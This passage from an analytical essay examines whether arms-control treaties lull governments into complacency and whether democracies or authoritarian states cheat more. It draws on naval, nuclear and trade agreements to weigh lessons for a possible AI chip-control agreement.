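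The Chayeses' followers credit the new rule's visibility, and Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention. Since both came in together, the case can't show which mattered more. It does show that negotiators can sometimes replace a promise about conduct that can't be checked with one about equipment that can. Counting AI chips relies on the same idea.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in ideas, technology, prices and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they complain that governments don't know how to bring about such changes on purpose.

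### Whether agreements make governments careless

The fear that agreements lull states into complacency is at least as old as the first test ban. In 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "the fear of a euphoria in the West". The Senate therefore demanded the safeguards described earlier. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014), those safeguards led to more than 700 underground tests.

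*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) examined the history of American agreements to test the charge that they had lulled the United States into spending less on defence. It found that they had not, and that the evidence suggested the opposite. The book includes a chapter on lulling by Sean Lynn-Jones. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the book, which might suggest a bias towards arms control, though the agency's own director under Reagan was a sceptic.

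An agreement can increase spending because presidents have to offer programmes in return for support, as Kennedy did with those tests. Negotiations can also protect a weapon from budget cuts. In 1970 the Nixon administration told Congress that it needed its unpopular missile-defence system as something to trade away, and the system survived. The Reagan administration later made the same argument for the MX missile, although Woolf finds no evidence that the administration ever planned to give the missile up.

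US defence spending also rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, while the United States was negotiating on both medium-range and strategic missiles. But Reagan had been elected promising a build-up, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. American spending fell in the early 1970s, around the time of SALT I, but the withdrawal from Vietnam explains most of that. Total spending depends on too many other things to show what effect a treaty had.

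Sceptics have a better argument about particular weapons. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg, 2021), published by the institute where Dodge works, says that the United States cut its arsenal under treaties and often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow kept deploying better missiles and evading the rules. But the neglect was greatest after the Cold War, when the United States would probably have lost interest in nuclear weapons even without treaties. The interwar navy remains the strongest American example of lulling, though the Depression makes the effect of the treaties harder to isolate.

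Koubi found that military spending did not stay down for long, which counts equally against lasting complacency and lasting restraint. The results therefore support neither critics who say treaties disarm honest states nor supporters who say treaties save much money.

This evidence does not measure how closely governments watch their rivals. A government could spend more on weapons and still stop looking for a rival's hidden programme. Budgets for intelligence on a particular weapon would be better evidence, but governments keep most of them secret. The case that agreements do not lull governments into complacency is therefore fairly strong for American defence spending and much less certain for intelligence.

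### Who breaks agreements, and who gets caught

Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that democracies will comply while authoritarian states cheat is also an old one. The American writer Norman Podhoretz warned Reagan that arms treaties would bring "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", as he thought the naval treaties had. The Soviet biological weapons programme and German and Japanese cheating on naval limits support his view.

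Democracies break agreements when enough voters or companies want them to. Downs and colleagues list European subsidies for oilseeds, American quotas on sugar and Canadian restrictions on fish exports, all contrary to GATT. Rich countries were also often the main violators of fishing limits. These governments could have complied but were protecting industries at home, so their violations are hard to describe as the result of the accident or incapacity that the Chayeses emphasised.

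A secret breach of an arms agreement can threaten a rival's survival, unlike a breach of a sugar quota. But the record of naval agreements is also mixed. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The US Navy relied on a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons of protection on existing ships, so this was partly a dispute over wording. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than Japan had announced, and Japan kept the excess secret.

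In these cases, democracies tend to break rules openly, with a legal excuse, while closed states tend to break them in secret. A secret breach is worse for the other side, which can't prepare for it. So Dodge and Hochberg are probably right about the danger, even if they overstate how reliably democracies obey the rules.

Any estimate of the gap's size depends on uneven evidence. Suppose an open state and a closed one have each accepted 100 obligations, and each breaks ten. If outsiders discover 90% of the open state's breaches and 30% of the closed state's, they will count nine against three, and the closed state will look more honest. Now suppose they also wrongly accuse the closed state over 5% of the obligations it has kept, because it won't let anyone check. That adds four or five false accusations, bringing the closed state's total to seven or eight, more than half of them wrong.

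The United States missed most of Japan's violations of naval limits. It also repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on the size of nuclear tests, though the tests were probably legal.

Historians have a similar problem with motives. Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984) covers the domestic politics of arms control almost entirely from the American side, because little was known about the Soviet side. Miller thought domestic opposition might have mattered just as much in Moscow, and noted a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get one agreement. Many Soviet records remain closed, so scholars who can describe in detail how Congress and the Pentagon constrained American presidents may wrongly assume that Soviet leaders faced no such limits.

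The government records that have been opened tend to belong to states that lost wars or collapsed, such as Germany, Japan, Iraq and, in part, the Soviet Union, so their cheating is unusually well documented. China's government has not fallen or lost a war to an occupier, so a short list of proven Chinese violations would be weak evidence that China keeps its agreements. The record of other authoritarian states is only a rough guide to whether China would break an AI agreement.
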